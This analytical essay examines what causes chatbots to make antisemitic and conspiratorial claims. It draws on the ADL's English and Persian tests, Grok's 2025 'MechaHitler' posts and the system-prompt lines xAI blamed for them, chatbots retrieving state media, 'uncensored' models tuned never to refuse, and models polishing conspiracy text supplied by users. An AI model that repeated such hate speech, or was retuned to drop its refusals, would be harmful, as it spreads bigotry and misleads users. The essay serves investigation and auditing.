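The ADL's Index divides antisemitism into "anti-Jewish" and "anti-Zionist" content, and has a separate category for extremism. People disagree about when hostility to Zionism becomes antisemitism, so each score depends partly on the ADL's definition. Models were generally better at rejecting older myths, such as Jewish control of the media, than at rejecting anti-Zionist and extremist theories.

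### The same questions in English and Persian

In March 2026, during the war between Iran and the United States and Israel, the ADL put the same questions to four chatbots in English and Persian. ADL's *Lost in Translation*, published that July, says there were eight prompts and that each model answered each prompt ten times in each language. But the total it gives, 800 responses, would require ten prompts, and one of its examples is labeled "Prompt 10".

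All four chatbots rejected antisemitic ideas more clearly in English than in Persian. When asked whether American behavior toward Iran was "Jewlike", Gemini called the term antisemitic in English, but in Persian it usually discussed national interests and strategy. Grok answered in English that there was "no credible evidence" that Donald Trump was a puppet for the Jews. One Persian answer said that he was not a puppet "in the strictest sense", then stressed the Israeli prime minister's influence over him.

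These answers mostly reject the claims more weakly rather than affirm them. In The Jerusalem Post's *World's top AI platforms ignore or deny antisemitism in Persian*, the ADL's chief executive says that the models "fueled conspiracy theories about Jews", which goes further than the study. The ADL applied a Western framework for identifying antisemitism. One question used the word "Jewlike", which is a common insult in Persian but strange and obviously hostile in English, so its two versions were not quite equivalent. Gemini translated the Persian answers into English for the analysis, and a native speaker checked only a small sample.

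The ADL thinks the gap reflects training data, because Persian text seldom identifies and rejects antisemitism as openly as English text does. This is plausible, since Waight and colleagues found a similar language gap in answers about governments. But the ADL did not test it, and differences in web search could explain much of the gap. ChatGPT's English answers contained nearly 300 links, while its Persian answers contained none. Claude may have searched the web for only some of its Persian answers, since some treated the war as hypothetical and another gave the date it began, though the ADL's method of copying Claude's answers lost any links. An answer based on current news reports is likely to be more specific, and to reject a conspiracy theory more firmly, than one based only on training data.

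### Grok's instructions and the posts it read

The best-documented antisemitic episode involving a chatbot occurred on July 8, 2025. Grok, which Elon Musk's company xAI runs on the social network X, replied to posts about a troll account named Cindy Steinberg that had called children who died in floods in Texas "future fascists". According to PinkNews' *Musk’s AI firm forced to delete chatbot posts after Grok rebrands itself* (2025), a user asked Grok only to identify the person in a screenshot. Grok gave the name and added, "and that surname? Every damn time, as they say". Czopek's *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (2025) explains that the phrase refers to an antisemitic meme about Jewish surnames. Grok also recommended Hitler to deal with "anti-white hate" and called itself "MechaHitler".

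xAI gave its explanation a few days later, and Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes it at length. Late on July 7, a software update had added old instructions to the system, and they remained active for 16 hours. xAI then ran ablations, which means that it removed parts of the instructions to see which ones made a difference. It blamed three lines:

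- one that told Grok it was "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct"
- one that told it to understand the tone and context of a post and reflect them in its reply
- one that told it to reply like a human and keep the conversation engaging

xAI said that these lines led Grok to repeat the views already expressed in a thread, including hate speech, and that the update was independent of the underlying language model.

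An ablation is good evidence in principle, because it changes the instructions but not the model. But xAI's statement gives no numbers, and the company had an interest in blaming a software accident. Its first statement, quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Musk's xAI Working to Remove Grok's 'Inappropriate' Posts* (2025), had instead mentioned training and updating the model. xAI had also changed Grok's published instructions the previous weekend, telling it not to avoid politically incorrect claims. NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) reports that xAI removed that line on the day of the outburst. An outsider cannot separate the effects of these changes.

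The historian Angus Johnston rejected the claim that Grok was only echoing other people. According to Samaa TV, he pointed out that Grok had started one of the most widely shared exchanges, with no earlier bigoted post in the thread. This suggests that echoing was not the only cause. Grok's instructions could still be a cause, since it could follow an instruction to be offensive without a bigoted post to copy.

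An incident in May 2025 was easier to diagnose. Grok brought up "white genocide" in South Africa, a false claim about the murder of white farmers, when users asked about baseball, animals and taxes. A claim that a chatbot repeats regardless of the question probably comes from its system prompt, and xAI said that someone had changed Grok's without authorization.

### What a chatbot finds on the web

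A week after the outburst, xAI reported a case in which retrieval was clearly responsible. According to the company's statement, which Willison quotes, its new model, Grok 4, had no answer when users asked for its surname, so it searched the internet and found the MechaHitler meme. xAI had released Grok 4 on July 9, one day after the posts that started the meme, so the model could hardly have learned it in pretraining. The company changed the model's instructions instead of retraining it. The Decoder (2025) quotes the new instructions, which told Grok not to base its responses on the stated beliefs of "past Grok", Musk or xAI.

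Retrieval can also introduce propaganda on a larger scale. For *AI-Amplified Narratives* (2026), the Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), an American think tank, asked ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini about 180 questions on Gaza, Ukraine and Taiwan, each ending with a request to cite sources. The chatbots cited at least one state-aligned source in 57% of their responses. Even among neutral questions about Ukraine, 20% led to citations of the Russian outlets Pravda and TASS.

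The 57% figure depends on a broad definition. FDD's own experts classified the sources and counted Al Jazeera, which receives most of its money from Qatar's government and was the third-most cited source in the study. The figure would be lower if Al Jazeera were considered editorially independent. The study also measured citations, not false claims, antisemitic or otherwise, and the answers were often milder than the pages they cited. In one case, ChatGPT wrote that Israel controlled more than half of Gaza and cited pages that put the share at 70% and 81%.

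FDD partly blames training data, because state media are free to read and many Western newspapers block AI companies' crawlers. But the citations come from retrieval, so the chatbot could still find Pravda's articles through search even if they were removed from the next training corpus. Blocking the site in the search tool would stop the citations immediately.

### Chatbots tuned to be "uncensored"

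A company can also deliberately make a chatbot more likely to state conspiracy theories. Euronews' *Uncensored AI* (2026) reports that conservative influencers are using an "alternative" chatbot to spread disinformation. An "uncensored" chatbot could be an existing model that a developer has trained on conspiratorial answers, trained never to refuse a request, or given new instructions. In the first case, an investigator might trace a claim to those answers. In the other two, the claim would have to come from pretraining, retrieval or the user.

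Tuning a model on even a small set of examples could change its answers on subjects that the examples do not cover. This happened when Joshi and colleagues trained Alpaca on false answers. An "uncensored" chatbot might therefore deny the Holocaust even if none of its tuning examples mention it.

Such examples might come from X users. In June 2025, Musk asked them to post "divisive facts" that he could use to train Grok. Czopek found many falsehoods among the replies, including claims that Michelle Obama is a man and that COVID-19 vaccines had caused millions of unexplained deaths. She does not report whether xAI used the replies. If it did, an investigator with a list of them could trace these claims far more easily than claims from a web crawl.

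Post-training can also change a model's audit results unintentionally. In the ADL's test of open models, which included two closed ones for comparison, the software flagged 26% of GPT-5's responses as harmful and none of the older GPT-4o's. The ADL suggests this was partly because OpenAI had designed GPT-5 to give safe partial answers where GPT-4o would have refused. Longer answers also contain more words that a keyword search could flag.

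### Claims the user supplies

In *CONSPIRED*, Bates, Glockner and colleagues (2025) tested how models treat false text from a user. They paired each of 50 claims that fact-checkers had refuted with an excerpt from a conspiracy article on a similar subject. They asked six models to rewrite each text to "sound more journalistic". On average, the models complied without objection for 40.3% of the conspiracy excerpts and 19.7% of the refuted claims. GPT-4o fully rejected only three of the 50 excerpts.

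Bates and colleagues conclude that conspiracy theories get past safeguards that stop other misinformation. Some of this difference may arise because they chose the most sensational of several similar excerpts, and because a passage of prose is more natural to rewrite than a bare claim. In either case, the user supplied the false statements. A model that polishes a paragraph about a Jewish plot has failed to reject it, but might never mention the plot if asked who runs the world's banks.

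### A procedure for finding the cause

An investigator who sees a chatbot make an antisemitic claim can remove the possible causes one at a time. Many companies sell access to their models through an application programming interface (API), a connection for software developers that often lets a user turn off web search and write the system prompt. The table shows what each step could reveal and whether an outsider could carry it out with a closed model.

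| Step | If the claim disappears | If the claim remains | With a closed model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switch retrieval off | The answer depended on a page or post that the chatbot looked up | The chatbot does not need to look the claim up | Often possible |
| Remove the system prompt | The answer depended on the operator's instructions | The instructions are not necessary | Partly possible |
| Give the base model a neutral opening | Post-training probably made the model affirm the claim | Pretraining is enough to produce the claim | Not possible |
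| Rephrase the question neutrally | The user's wording supplied or invited the claim | The model offers the claim by itself | Possible |
| Ask in another language | The cause is specific to one language | The cause is not specific to one language | Possible |

The last step is to search the training corpus, if it is publicly available. Finding a matching passage would not prove that the chatbot's answer depended on it, and finding none would rule out only word-for-word copying.

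The investigator should ask the question many times at each step, because a chatbot can answer the same question differently each time. If a chatbot affirms a myth in 5% of its answers, the chance that it never does so in $n$ attempts is $0.95^n$. With ten attempts, as in the ADL's Persian study, that chance is about 60%. It takes 59 attempts to bring it below 5%. Without enough repetition, an investigator could switch off retrieval, see the claim disappear by chance and wrongly conclude that retrieval caused it.

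Causes can also combine. Grok might not have posted the meme about Jewish surnames without the three lines in its instructions. But even with those lines, a model could not have used the meme if it had appeared neither in the training data nor in a post given to the model. If a claim disappears after one change, it depended on what was changed, but it may have had other causes too. Restoring the conditions one at a time would show which combinations are enough to produce the claim.

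The API gives outsiders only a partial view of a closed model, because the company may add hidden instructions and the version it sells to developers may differ from the one in its chatbot. xAI now publishes Grok's system prompts, so an outsider could add the three lines back and repeat the ablations, though on a current model rather than the one that wrote the posts in July 2025. For an open model such as Olmo 3, an investigator can carry out every step in the procedure.

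### Whether the claims come from the training data

When NPR asked about Grok's posts, Patrick Hall, who teaches data ethics at George Washington University, said he was not surprised, because developers initially train language models on unfiltered online data. He also blamed the changes to Grok's instructions. The first explanation is in one sense true of anything a model writes, since a model learns all its language from training. It is useful only if it means the model would not have produced the claim after training on different text.

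In that sense, training data is the wrong explanation for the surname "MechaHitler", which Grok 4 found on the web, for the sources that chatbots cited in FDD's study, and for the conspiracy theories that Bates and colleagues pasted into their prompts. In the "white genocide" incident, Grok had probably learned about the theory in training, but that does not explain why it raised the subject with people who had asked about baseball.

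The evidence that training data is the cause is strongest for the stereotype in the invented biographies. The prompts described no Jewish traits, but models from three companies gave similar traits to characters with Jewish names, and American readers noticed the same pattern. Such a widespread stereotype most likely comes from a very large number of books, articles and posts. Gutman and Gilead write cautiously that models "may have identified and encoded such cultural templates", in a passage quoted in Jewish News' *AI chatbots found to mirror antisemitic stereotypes, Israeli study warns*. Their study did not compare base models with assistants, so it cannot separate the effects of pretraining and post-training.

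The evidence partly supports the explanation for Grok's remark about Jewish surnames. None of the three lines that xAI blamed mentions Jews, so Grok must have taken the meme from its training or from posts it read at the time. If Johnston is right that one exchange began without a bigoted post, training is the more likely source in that case, unless Grok found such posts elsewhere on X. Alex Mahadevan of the Poynter Institute told Czopek that xAI had partly trained Grok on X posts, so Grok could have encountered the same kind of post during training or while replying. Nobody outside xAI can search the training data to find out. The YouTube script's sentence about central banks probably also drew on a narrative learned in training, since the narrative is common and the prompt was simple.

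No one has traced any of these claims to a specific document or website in a model's training data. At most, the evidence supports a broad kind of text as the source. Even the kind of text is unknown for the Persian answers, but the ADL could narrow down the causes by repeating its questions in both languages with web search switched off. If the gap between the languages disappeared, retrieval would explain it. If it remained, researchers could look for the same gap in an open model and then test that model's base version. Similar treatment of the myths in both languages by the base model would point to weaker post-training in Persian. If the base model affirmed them more often in Persian, that would point to the Persian text in its pretraining corpus.
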